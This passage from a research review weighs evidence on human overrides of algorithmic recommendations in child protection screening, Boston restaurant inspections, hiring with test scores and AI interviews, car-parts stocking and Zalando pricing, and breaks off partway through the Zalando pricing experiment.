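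In the latest version of the paper, from February 2026, children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. In August 2025, Grimon and Mills had reported a 29% fall in injury admissions. Both versions used the same number of reports, so the difference presumably comes from how they measured or analysed the injuries.

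Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' discussion notes and concluded that the score had freed workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on things like the family's structure and what had recently changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases, and they did not come from investigating more of the children with high scores.

Teams with the score also investigated fewer of the Black children it rated low-risk, without a detectable increase in harm. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, and the reductions in racial and other gaps in harm were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

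Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, also found benefits in a randomised evaluation of 4,752 reports in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer children had later reports of maltreatment. There was no evidence that racial disparities widened. Later reports are a less direct measure of harm than injuries, because they depend on someone noticing a problem and calling.

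Both trials tested whether a score helps people who are free to ignore it. Neither compared those people with an algorithm that decides alone, which Grimon and Mills say would have been legally and practically impossible in their county. They instead estimated statistically how well the algorithm could have done alone, and concluded that teams with the score would probably have done better. That conclusion is less certain than the fall in injuries because it depends on assumptions about decisions that nobody made.

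### When people miss errors

Automation bias, accepting a machine's output because a machine produced it, can lead people to miss problems or act on false alarms. The Allegheny workers mostly avoided overlooking high-risk families, but the 41 mistaken flags leave open whether they sometimes trusted false alarms.

Laboratory studies are less encouraging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants in simulated cases with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support affected their judgements.

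*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested directly whether people correct the worst mistakes. It asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school pupils had done in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject, along with a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The two kinds of prediction were almost identical, and participants knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some participants had to accept the prediction, and others could change it. They learned how accurate they had been only after the experiment ended.

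Participants who could change the predictions did so 63% of the time and made them slightly worse. Their final answers were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who had no choice. They adjusted 64% of the better predictions but only 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. When they adjusted one of the worst predictions, they also moved it less, by 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the better ones.

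Automation bias explains only part of this. Participants were just as reluctant to fix a large error when the prediction came from a person, although when they did make a change, they moved the model's predictions slightly less than another person's. They more likely missed the large errors because they had no way to recognise them. The model used the same nine facts they had, so its worst predictions were presumably about pupils whose results were unusual for someone with that profile.

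The errors at the hotline were different because the tool had lost information that workers could still find in the file or hear from the caller. In a summary of their experiment, Sele and Chugunova say that the results of human monitoring are likely to depend on the system's reliability and the monitor's expertise and access to the information behind a recommendation. The Allegheny workers had professional experience and access to the records. They also saw a risk score and had to decide what to do about it, whereas the students started from an answer already filled in.

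These differences suggest that staff can make up for a fault in the data if they have a separate source for the missing facts and time to check it. There is much less reason to expect them to catch errors that arise because a family's behavior is inherently hard to predict. They would also struggle if the records were wrong, because a worker who checked the file would find the same mistake that had distorted the score.

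Even the hotline's success may partly depend on when the fault occurred. Many of the workers had learned to read the records before the scores were introduced, and Fogliato and colleagues don't know whether people hired later would do as well.

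## Restaurant inspectors who could ignore the list

The scores at the child-protection hotline were often wrong, and the workers were right to disregard them. The inspectors in the 2016 restaurant pilot ignored most of the advice they received, although it was better. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) identified the city as Boston in an early draft of their research, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*

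### Three ways to choose a restaurant

Boston had 20 to 30 inspectors, who each covered at least one of 22 wards or neighbourhoods. They had to visit every restaurant twice a year but had time to reach only about 40% of them, so the order of visits mattered. A minor fault, such as standing water, counted for one point. A critical violation, such as fruit flies, counted for two, and a direct risk of food poisoning, such as a faulty refrigerator, for five.

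For the first ranking, the head inspector asked inspectors before each two-week period to list restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. Glaeser and colleagues treated these rankings as predictions of where the violations were, because the department had told inspectors to put risky restaurants first.

The second ranking used each restaurant's average number of violations at past inspections. A café with 4, 10 and 7 violations at its last three inspections would average 7 and rank above one that averaged 5.

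The third came from a random forest, a model that builds many decision trees and averages their predictions. Each tree sorts restaurants using yes-or-no questions. Boston's model had 1,001 trees and used past inspections and data from the review site Yelp, such as star ratings, price range and how often reviewers wrote words like "unclean".

The city found this model through an open contest that more than 700 people signed up for. Yelp paid the winners at least $1,000 each. In *Crowdsourcing City Government*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues describe such contests as a way for cities to get prediction tools they lack the resources to build. On paper, the winning model was about 40% more efficient than the inspectors at finding violations.

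City staff took equal numbers of restaurants from the top of each of the three rankings, removed duplicates and shuffled the rest into one list for each inspector. The department presented the lists as a "new way of doing inspections" and asked inspectors to start at the top. It told them that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but did not explicitly say that an algorithm had chosen them.

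The researchers shuffled the lists to make the comparison fair. An inspector who started at the top and ran out of time would have visited roughly the same share of each ranking's choices, so her results would have been a random sample of all three. Because inspectors ranked their own choices first, the researchers also knew where they would have gone without advice.

### What the inspectors did

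Inspectors did not work down the list. In their 2022 draft, Glaeser and colleagues looked at the 674 restaurants that at least one ranking had placed in its top 20:

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Visited | Share visited | Average violation points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Past average only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 11.7 |
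| More than one ranking | 176 | 52 | 30% | 14.5 |

Restaurants chosen only by an algorithm had about five more points than those chosen only by an inspector, equivalent to one extra food-poisoning risk per restaurant. But inspectors were twice as likely to visit their own choices, and nearly all inspectors favored their own choices. Restaurants that appeared in more than one ranking were the worst, and inspectors skipped 70% of them.

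A different analysis of the data in the 2019 draft showed much the same pattern. Inspectors' choices averaged 8.2 points, and the algorithms' choices averaged 4.0 to 4.5 points more. Inspectors visited 61% of their own top choices and just under a third of each algorithm's. Glaeser and colleagues also concluded in their 2024 article that both algorithms predicted violations substantially better, but that decisions did not improve as a result.

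The two algorithms did about equally well, and their choices differed by only 0.15 points on average. But the sample was so small that the true difference could be about four points in either direction, so the pilot doesn't show that the Yelp data was useless. Still, the results suggest that a department could beat its inspectors' rankings with an average anyone can calculate in a spreadsheet.

The draft's figures also give a rough estimate of how many more violation points the inspectors could have found with different choices. Excluding restaurants that appeared in more than one ranking, inspectors made 228 visits and found violations worth about 1,830 points. If they had followed the shuffled lists, they would have found about 2,020 points in the same number of visits, or 10% more. If they had visited all the algorithms' choices first and then used their remaining visits for their own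 choices, they would have found about 2,570 points, or 40% more than they actually found.

Even an inspector who followed the list could not have achieved most of the potential gain, because more than half of the restaurants with a single source were inspectors' own choices. This mix made sense for a pilot comparing the rankings, but a department that only wanted to find violations would have put the algorithms' choices first. The estimate also assumes that the skipped restaurants were as bad as the visited ones, but nobody checked this.

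### Whether the inspectors were serving other goals

The department cared about more than finding violations, so in the 2022 draft Glaeser and colleagues tested whether the overrides served any of four other goals.

When city staff asked inspectors why they had departed from the list, the most common answer was that it didn't account for distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that the nearest algorithm-ranked restaurant an inspector had skipped was often closer than the one the inspector visited next. This weakens the inspectors' explanation but doesn't refute it. A list could contain dozens of restaurants, so a skipped one would often be nearby, and going to the nearest restaurant each time doesn't always produce the shortest route for the day.

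Inspectors might also have been catching up on overdue inspections. The restaurants they chose had gone an average of 181 days without a visit, compared with 165 for those chosen by the past-average ranking and 153 for those chosen by the random forest. These differences fit that explanation, but they are small enough to be due to chance. The restaurants inspectors visited had gone only about eight days longer without a visit than the ones they skipped.

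The restaurants the algorithms chose had slightly more violations at all three levels of severity, although the differences were only marginally significant. The data therefore don't support a third possibility, that inspectors found fewer but more serious violations.

Finally, inspectors might have favoured busy restaurants, where one dirty kitchen can make more people ill. Glaeser and colleagues measured popularity by the number of Yelp reviews and found no significant difference between the inspectors' choices and the algorithms'. The restaurants that inspectors visited averaged slightly fewer reviews than those they skipped (141 compared with 158).

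In their 2024 article, Glaeser and colleagues describe the inspectors' intentions somewhat more favorably, writing that inspectors overrode the algorithms "partly to consider other organizational objectives without improving outcomes". An inspector may have been trying to save travel time and still have driven past a closer and dirtier restaurant.

The four tests leave out at least one goal that could justify some overrides. In the 2019 draft, Glaeser and colleagues found that about 54% of each algorithm's top choices served what they called ethnic cuisine, compared with 32% of the inspectors'. Some inspection departments worry about singling out these restaurants, and a city might accept finding fewer violations to spread its inspections more evenly. But neither draft shows that Boston's inspectors skipped restaurants for this reason. If the city was concerned about this, it could have limited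 the share of these restaurants when it made the lists.

Deterrence is another reason not to rely entirely on predictions. If owners learn that a clean record keeps inspectors away, some may become careless. The eight-week pilot was too short to show whether this would happen.

### How reliable the results are

Nobody knows how clean the skipped restaurants were, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Perhaps inspectors recognised the few really dirty restaurants among the algorithms' suggestions and visited only those. If so, the algorithms' high averages partly reflect the inspectors' skill.

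Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors had mainly visited the restaurants that the algorithms ranked highest, and found that they hadn't. But this test can't detect whether inspectors chose restaurants based on private information, because they could have such information about a restaurant at any rank.

The algorithm-only restaurants that inspectors visited averaged nearly 12 points. By a rough calculation, the ones they skipped would have to average about 5 for the algorithms' advantage to disappear, assuming that the restaurants inspectors chose themselves but skipped were as dirty as the ones they chose and visited. Inspectors who could tell the two groups apart that well should have put the dirty restaurants in their own rankings in the first place. This kind of selection may explain some of the algorithms' advantage, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of it.

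The city also changed how it made the lists for the last two periods. Inspectors weren't finishing them, so staff filled the new lists with restaurants left over from earlier ones, up to 47. As a result, the three rankings may no longer have contributed equally. When Glaeser and colleagues used only the first two periods, the restaurants the algorithms chose still had more than four extra points. The sample is small, with 57 visits to restaurants that only an algorithm had chosen.

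Another difficulty is that a violation counts only if an inspector records it. In Florida, Jin and Lee (2014) found in *A Tale of Repetition* that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors making a second visit. A bad record may therefore partly reflect a strict inspector. Some of this should cancel out in Boston, because the algorithms ranked restaurants within each ward and the same inspector usually covered the whole ward.

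*Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports that inspectors recorded fewer violations as they tired over the day and looked harder after inspecting an unusually bad restaurant. Inspectors' expectations could also have affected the Boston results, even though the lists were shuffled. An inspector knew which restaurants she had ranked herself, so she could infer that the data team had added the others because it expected violations. She may have searched those kitchens more thoroughly.

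### Rules of thumb and overconfidence

If the overrides did little for the department's other goals, inspectors must have had another reason for them. Glaeser and colleagues could not establish the reason, but thought inspectors were probably relying on their own ideas about which restaurants were dirty. People involved in the pilot said inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, older businesses and cheaper ones.

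The inspectors' rankings fit this description to some extent. The restaurants that only the inspectors chose were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 1.7 years for those only the random forest chose and 3.2 years for those only the past-average ranking chose. A tenth of the inspectors' group belonged to chains, compared with none of the random forest's. Most of the other differences were small.

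A rule of thumb like "check the old seafood places first" is useful when an inspector has nothing better to go on, but it becomes a problem when she uses it to reject a recommendation that is based on previous inspectors' findings. A recommendation to inspect a new sandwich shop with a terrible record might look like a mistake to her, although this is exactly the sort of place where the algorithm can help.

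She would rarely have learned from experience that she could choose better. The restaurants she chose averaged 6.8 points, so she usually found violations to record, and her judgement would have seemed sound. To see her mistakes, she would have had to compare those restaurants with the ones she had skipped. Glaeser and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people relied too heavily on their own forecasts even after learning that a statistical forecast was far more accurate.

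### Algorithm aversion

Some people may reject a recommendation because it comes from an algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the title phrase for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that predicts better. They suspected that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a human's. A driver who picks a slow route herself usually shrugs it off, but if her satnav picked it, she may stop trusting the satnav.

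They tested this in five experiments with almost 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and had to predict how well the applicant had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants and the true results. Another made its own predictions and saw how accurate they were. A third group did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

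The model was the better choice for all four groups. Its predictions were off by about 22 percentiles in the paid round, while participants' own were off by about 27. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Seeing their own results did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own predictions, even though their mistakes were larger than the model's.

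The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which they made nearly twice as much error as the model. It also happened when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

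Unrealistic expectations were part of the reason. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no results expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right. It placed 6. People could reasonably think less of the model after learning this, but switching to a human forecaster was less reasonable, because the human forecasters got only about 2 right on average.

Low expectations can't explain everything, though. Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants who still thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions. In this group, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model's results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

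Overconfidence probably played a part as well. Participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves, although these results come from separate experiments. They also trusted themselves more when the researchers made the target easier to hit, while their confidence in the model stayed about the same.

Managers can accept some predictions and reject others, but participants in these experiments had to choose one forecaster for the whole paid round. Participants also had no private information and little at stake. Dietvorst and colleagues did not know whether people would still avoid a model many times more accurate than themselves.

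MIT Sloan describes a later meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. It found that people preferred AI to a human only when they thought the AI was more capable and the task didn't seem to call for a personal approach. Forecasting sales, for example, can meet both conditions.

The preference for human advice may also depend on whether people have to act on it. According to the American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know*, another meta-analysis found a strong preference for human advice among people who had to decide whether to follow it, and a weaker one among people who were only judging it from the outside. This is a problem for employers, because managers with the final say always have to decide whether to follow the advice.

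Public officials describe more moderate habits when asked about their own behaviour. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed staff who used algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement. Avoiding the tool was the next most common response, and few simply deferred to it. These interviews depend on people describing their behaviour accurately, and Boston's inspectors could also have said that they combined the list with their own judgement.

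### Whether aversion explains what happened in Boston

In 2019, Glaeser and colleagues listed algorithm aversion as one possible reason for the overrides, but by the 2022 draft they considered it unlikely. The department had avoided calling the added restaurants algorithmic recommendations, and the inspectors reportedly liked the idea of using data to find violations.

The 2015 experiments give a further reason for doubt, because participants there turned against the model after seeing it make repeated errors. The inspectors had no such record of the algorithms' mistakes, and when they visited one of the added restaurants, they typically found more violations than at the restaurants they chose themselves. But the department had told them that the extra names came from data, and some may have guessed that an algorithm had chosen them.

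Glaeser and colleagues also considered whether inspectors were protecting owners they knew. They thought this unlikely because inspectors changed wards every two years and often saw a restaurant less than twice a year. Inspectors also favoured older businesses, whose owners they were more likely to know.

If the inspectors' main problem was too much faith in their own rules of thumb, hiding the algorithm from them was the wrong remedy. It may have made things worse, because an inspector who doesn't know why a restaurant is on her list has little reason to prefer it to one she chose herself. The department could have told her that the sandwich shop had failed its last three inspections, or shown her every two weeks how her choices compared with the added ones. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that clearer explanations and stronger incentives might help, but the pilot tested neither.

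Boston kept experimenting with targeted inspections for a few years and then ended the programme. The department went back to its old system, which set priorities using only the number of inspections each restaurant was due and complaints about specific incidents.

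## Hiring managers and job-test scores

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied overrides on a much larger scale than the Boston pilot, using records of about 266,000 people hired at 15 firms. The records included how long each worker stayed, whether or not the manager had followed the recommendation.

The firms all hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job. Hoffman and colleagues couldn't name it, but compared it to data entry, marking standardised tests and call-centre work. Turnover was high. Half of the workers who left had stayed 99 days or less, even though every firm paid for training that lasted from a week or two to a couple of months. Hoffman and colleagues therefore used job tenure, or how long a worker stayed, as their main measure of a good hire.

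### The colour ratings

The firms bought an online test that took applicants 30 to 60 minutes. It covered personality, technical skills and reasoning, and included a tryout of part of the job. The vendor had compared earlier applicants' answers with how they later did at work, especially how soon they left. Its algorithm used the results to rate each new applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). About 48% of applicants were green, 32% yellow and 20% red.

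The managers who saw these ratings were recruiters in human resources departments, and they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. They had previously relied on interviews and résumés. The firms now encouraged them to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. The managers hired 23% of green applicants, 18% of yellow ones and 8% of red ones.

Firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare locations that already had it with those that didn't yet. If one office started using the test in March and another in September, they could use the second office to see what happened to tenure without the test between those months. They also adjusted for local unemployment, year-to-year changes at each firm, and existing trends at each location.

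The test increased tenure by just over 25%, or about 14% counting only workers who had already left. The share of workers who stayed at least a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. Offices that adopted the test early did not have unusually high or low turnover beforehand, so the gain is less likely to reflect which offices adopted it first. But the firms had chosen to buy the test, and other firms might gain less from it.

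### Counting exceptions

These gains came while managers were free to ignore the ratings. To find out whether that freedom helped, Hoffman and colleagues counted what they called exceptions. A manager makes an exception when she hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one goes unhired. They counted exceptions within an applicant pool, meaning everyone whom the same manager was considering for jobs at the same location in the same month:

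Exceptions = (yellows hired × greens not hired) + (reds hired × greens and yellows not hired)

They then divided this number by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and number of jobs. The result, the exception rate, runs from 0 to 1. Without this step, a manager with few green applicants and many jobs to fill would look different from her colleagues just because of her circumstances.

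In a hypothetical example, a manager has four jobs to fill and ten applicants: five green, three yellow and two red. She would make the most exceptions by hiring both reds and two yellows. Each red hire would count as six exceptions, one for each of the five greens and one yellow she passed over. Each yellow hire would count as five, one for each green. The maximum is therefore 12 + 10 = 22.

| Whom she hires | Exceptions | Exception rate |
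|---|---|---|
| 4 greens | 0 | 0% |
| 3 greens, 1 yellow | 2 | 9% |
| 3 greens, 1 red | 5 | 23% |
| 2 greens, 1 yellow, 1 red | 8 | 36% |
| 2 yellows, 2 reds | 22 | 100% |

A manager who hired four applicants at random from this pool would have an average exception rate of about 38%. A single red hire can count as several exceptions, so the rate differs from the share of hires that were overrides.

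The real pools had an average of 260 applicants and an average exception rate of 22%. Most managers paid some attention to the ratings, since 86% of workers came from pools where the manager made fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced.

### Managers who made more exceptions

Workers left sooner if their manager made more exceptions. Among managers at the same location with similar numbers of applicants and similar mixes of test-score colours, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) was associated with roughly 6% shorter tenure. By the same estimate, a firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers were all at the 90th.

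The test also helped less in places where managers overruled it more often. At a location with an average exception rate, it lengthened tenure by about 26%. The estimates imply a gain of about 10% where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average, and about 46% where it was one standard deviation below.

Hoffman and colleagues use a simple model to explain why these results count against the managers. An applicant is worth *a* to the firm. The manager also cares about something else, *b*, which has nothing to do with the applicant's value to the firm. She hires the people who give her the highest payoff:

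U = (1 − k)a + kb

Here *k*, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much the manager's choices depend on the wrong things. Suppose a green applicant has a = 10 and b = 0, and a yellow applicant who shares the manager's love of sailing has a = 8 and b = 6. If k is 0.1, the green applicant scores 9 and the yellow one 7.8, so the manager hires the green applicant. If k is 0.5, the scores are 5 and 7, so she hires the yellow applicant.

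In the full model, the manager has only an imperfect impression of *a*, perhaps from an interview. She makes more exceptions when that impression is more accurate, because she has more good reasons to depart from the ratings, but she also makes more when *k* is higher. The number of exceptions therefore doesn't show whether a manager is well informed or biased, but the quality of her hires can. If managers made exceptions only because of private information, exceptions would improve hires on average, and managers who made more of them would get hires at least as good as their colleagues'. In the firms' records, managers who made more exceptions got worse hires, so many of the exceptions were probably reversals of good advice.

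The model doesn't identify why managers made bad exceptions, because the term *b* covers both favouritism and honest mistakes, such as a manager overestimating her ability to judge people in interviews.

A more direct test compares individual applicants. Sometimes a manager hired a yellow applicant ahead of a green one, and the green applicant got a job at the firm in a later month. If the manager had known something important, the yellow worker should have stayed longer. The green workers stayed about 4% longer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the manager had initially chosen a red applicant, the passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red workers, and the passed-over yellow applicants about 12% longer.

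This comparison partly addresses the problem of selectively observed outcomes, because it includes outcomes for some applicants whom the manager first rejected. But somebody later chose to hire them, so they may have been better than the applicants who never got a job. The results are also much clearer for reds than for yellows, so a manager who chose a yellow applicant over a green one may have lost very little.

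### Other explanations

A manager might accept a worker who will leave sooner but do better work in the meantime. Hoffman and colleagues checked for this using output per hour, such as the number of calls a worker handles, which they had for about a quarter of the workers. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. A one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with 0.11 fewer units per hour, against an average of 8.4. This difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a tiny improvement.

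This answers the objection for speed, but the figures don't measure everything an employer might value, such as politeness to callers. They also include only workers who finished training, so they leave out many who quit early. Still, the workers did a single task and didn't depend on teammates, so a manager had fewer hidden qualities to spot than in most jobs.

Another possibility is that managers with many exceptions faced harder labour markets. The firms' records didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired yellows after green applicants turned her down would appear to have made exceptions. If her town had plenty of other jobs, the workers she hired might also leave quickly, and she would look like a poor judge of applicants when she had been unlucky.

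Hoffman and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same location and averaging each manager's exceptions over many pools. The result held when they repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where the manager was less likely to have run out of willing green applicants. They could not rule out that some managers regularly got worse applicants than colleagues in the same office, for instance because they recruited for the night shift. But this would have to happen among managers whose pools looked alike on paper.

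The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, so it does not show that every exception was a mistake. The better managers, who made fewer, may have made some good ones. The reds they hired seem to have stayed longer than those hired by managers who made many exceptions, which would make sense if the better managers overrode the test only for unusually promising people. But greens outlasted yellows and yellows outlasted reds whatever the manager's exception rate, so no group of managers made exceptions good enough to reverse the ranking.

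Hoffman and colleagues accept that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and might be a mistake when managers have valuable private information. They warn that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs with more complex tasks. In an interview for Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, Hoffman said that the link between overrides and shorter tenure "was not uniform across all managers", and that firms should guide people's judgement rather than replace it entirely.

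### Hiring with newer AI

Hoffman and colleagues inferred the effect of discretion from differences between managers, because no firm had randomly taken discretion away from some of them. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to that test. It compared three ways for an organisation to screen applicants for teaching jobs: people alone, people with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone. Automated screening raised the rate of successful hiring by about 11 percentage points over people alone, a 73% improvement, which implies a rise from roughly 15% to 26%.

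People who received the same AI's advice did no better than people without it. In a later summary, Awuah and colleagues explain that the evaluators systematically disregarded the recommendations because they thought GPT-4 couldn't identify which signs of teaching quality mattered. This experiment measures the effect of overrides, which made the results much worse overall. However, not every override necessarily reversed good advice, and successful hiring is not the same as good teaching.

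People can also accept advice too readily and correct too few of a model's errors. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes an experiment in which 528 participants screened résumés with an AI's recommendation on whether to interview each applicant. They followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. Participants saw only about five résumés at once, and a preference for certain names is hard to notice in so small a group.

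Other recent studies compare people's judgement with an AI's without letting either override the other. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same recorded interviews for technology jobs. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting applicants' career success a year later, measured by whether applicants had found work and how senior it was. The recruiters tended to let an applicant's first answer influence how they scored the later ones, and their scores varied with the time of day. These faults might explain some of the bad exceptions in Hoffman and colleagues' data, but a recruiter who sees the AI's score may judge differently from one who doesn't.

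In the largest of the recent experiments, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI gave no recommendation. A human recruiter reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whether to offer them a job.

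| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of those interviewed by the AI were still in the job after a month, compared with 57% of those interviewed by a human. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a later version that the workers' productivity did not fall, so recruiters didn't simply become more lenient. The AI covered a median of nine topics per interview, compared with five for the recruiters, so the person making the decision probably had more information.

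In this experiment, the AI collected information and a person used it, so the results can't show whether the recruiters' final decisions were better than an algorithm's would have been. Part of the benefit may have come from separating interviewing from judging, because recruiters who conducted an interview also judged it, while those who reviewed an AI interview had not taken part in it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI recruitment systems, cautions that the results come from one provider and one type of job.

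In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) also tested the value of information from an AI interview. All 1,108 applicants in their first experiment completed one, but only some recruiters saw the resulting report when they chose finalists. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen the report then interviewed the finalists. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The margin of error was wide, and two of the four researchers are affiliated with the company that makes the AI interviewer.

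Recruiters in both groups also saw an algorithm's score for each résumé. Those with the interview report chose applicants with lower résumé scores, yet more of their finalists passed. This result fits the case for letting people depart from a score when they have good evidence that was not used to calculate it, although Aka and colleagues did not set out to measure overrides. The evidence in this study came from another algorithm rather than from the recruiter's own impressions.

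## Retail managers who can change stock and prices

A retailer that sells the same product in many places can test a manager's override by applying it in some of them, ignoring it in others and comparing the profits. Hiring decisions are harder to check directly, because employers rarely find out how the applicants they rejected would have done.

### Car parts that buyers wanted to keep

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports a test of this kind that Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran with an American chain that sells replacement car parts. The chain's buyers decide which parts its shops stock. *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an article from Kushwaha's employer, George Mason University, explains why that choice is difficult. A car model has about 30,000 parts, and most of them fit no other model, so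 few customers want each one. A shop sells through its stock only about once a year. But a driver whose car has broken down won't wait for an order, so a shop that lacks the part loses the sale.

The chain's tool forecast demand for each part in each shop, using local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history. It flagged poor sellers so that buyers could remove them and free up space. Buyers overrode more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts.

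The experiment lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The chain honoured the buyers' overrides in some shops and followed the tool instead in a random selection of others. The shops where it honoured the overrides were 5.77% less profitable.

This is stronger evidence than the Boston inspections or the hiring records, because the chain saw the results of both choices. But it doesn't show the buyers' override precision, because a few expensive parts could account for much of the loss. It also covers only overrides in which a buyer keeps a part that the tool would remove.

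However, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for growth-stage parts, which were new to the market, according to George Mason University. The losses came from mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority of the range.

Even a large gain on some products may not show in an average like this. Suppose new parts brought in 5% of the chain's profit. A 23% gain on them would add only about 1.2% to the total. For the total to end up 5.77% lower, the buyers' overrides would have to reduce profit on everything else by about 7%.

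When a car part is new, there are few past sales to base a forecast on, and those few may be misleading. While a car is under warranty, repairs go through dealerships, which get their parts directly from the manufacturers. An independent chain may therefore sell very few of a part in its early years even if the part often fails, and the part's sales record would look much like that of a part nobody wants.

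Buyers can find out more by asking manufacturers what dealerships have been ordering, and Kesavan and Kushwaha learned in interviews that they do this all the time. A buyer who hears that dealerships keep reordering a certain water pump has a good reason to keep it on the shelf, and the tool has no record of the conversation. These conversations help less with a ten-year-old part, because the chain's own sales figures already show most of what a supplier could tell her.

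This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because the researchers didn't vary which buyers could talk to suppliers. If the explanation is right, the chain might not need buyers to review every flagged part in every shop. One suggestion from George Mason University is that buyers could choose which products the chain carries, and the algorithm could then decide which shops stock them.

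### How Zalando sets its prices

With the car-parts tool, buyers confirmed or rejected each removal. At Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, an algorithm sets the price of most products unless a manager changes it. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tested what happened when the company blocked managers' changes.

A new product starts at full price. Later, software chooses its discount each week, separately for each country. A forecasting model estimates how many units would sell at each of 15 discount levels, from 0% to 70%. A second program then picks the discount with the highest expected profit, while helping the company meet a revenue target. The company also limits the size of discounts and weekly price changes, so that an unreliable forecast can't cause a drastic price cut.

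Category managers can override the algorithm's recommendations. Each specialises in part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and an average product category contains about 39,000 products. The managers can lower a price but not raise it. A pricing manager in each country then approves or rejects the changes in batches, which can contain thousands of products. Pricing managers check only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country's targets, so category managers effectively choose the prices.

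In the period Huelden and colleagues studied, managers' changes covered about 7% of daily price observations. The products whose prices they changed brought in about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit. Products that need a large discount would probably have earned little profit anyway, so the low share of profit doesn't mean the overrides were mistakes.

### Blocking the overrides that looked worst

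Zalando didn't want to risk much money on its first experiment, so it blocked only overrides that its own forecasts rated poorly. The researchers ranked overrides by predicted margin difference, which is the difference between the profit margins the company expects at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price.

Suppose the algorithm would take 20% off a coat and a manager wants to take off 40%. The forecast margin is €500 at the algorithm's price and €450 at the manager's, so the manager's price looks €50 worse. For a pair of boots, the forecasts are €500 and €100, so her price looks €400 worse and the boots rank below the coat. The manager could still be right about either product, but to make up the €400 gap on the boots, she would need to have much more information than the forecasting model uses.

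The experiment used the bottom half of this ranking and covered 32,897 products in 12 countries over 15 days. The researchers randomly assigned whole groups of similar products, because a shopper who finds one black boot at full price may buy a discounted one instead. Zalando blocked the overrides for half of the groups and let them through for the rest. The category managers didn't know about the experiment, so they had no reason to change how they set prices.

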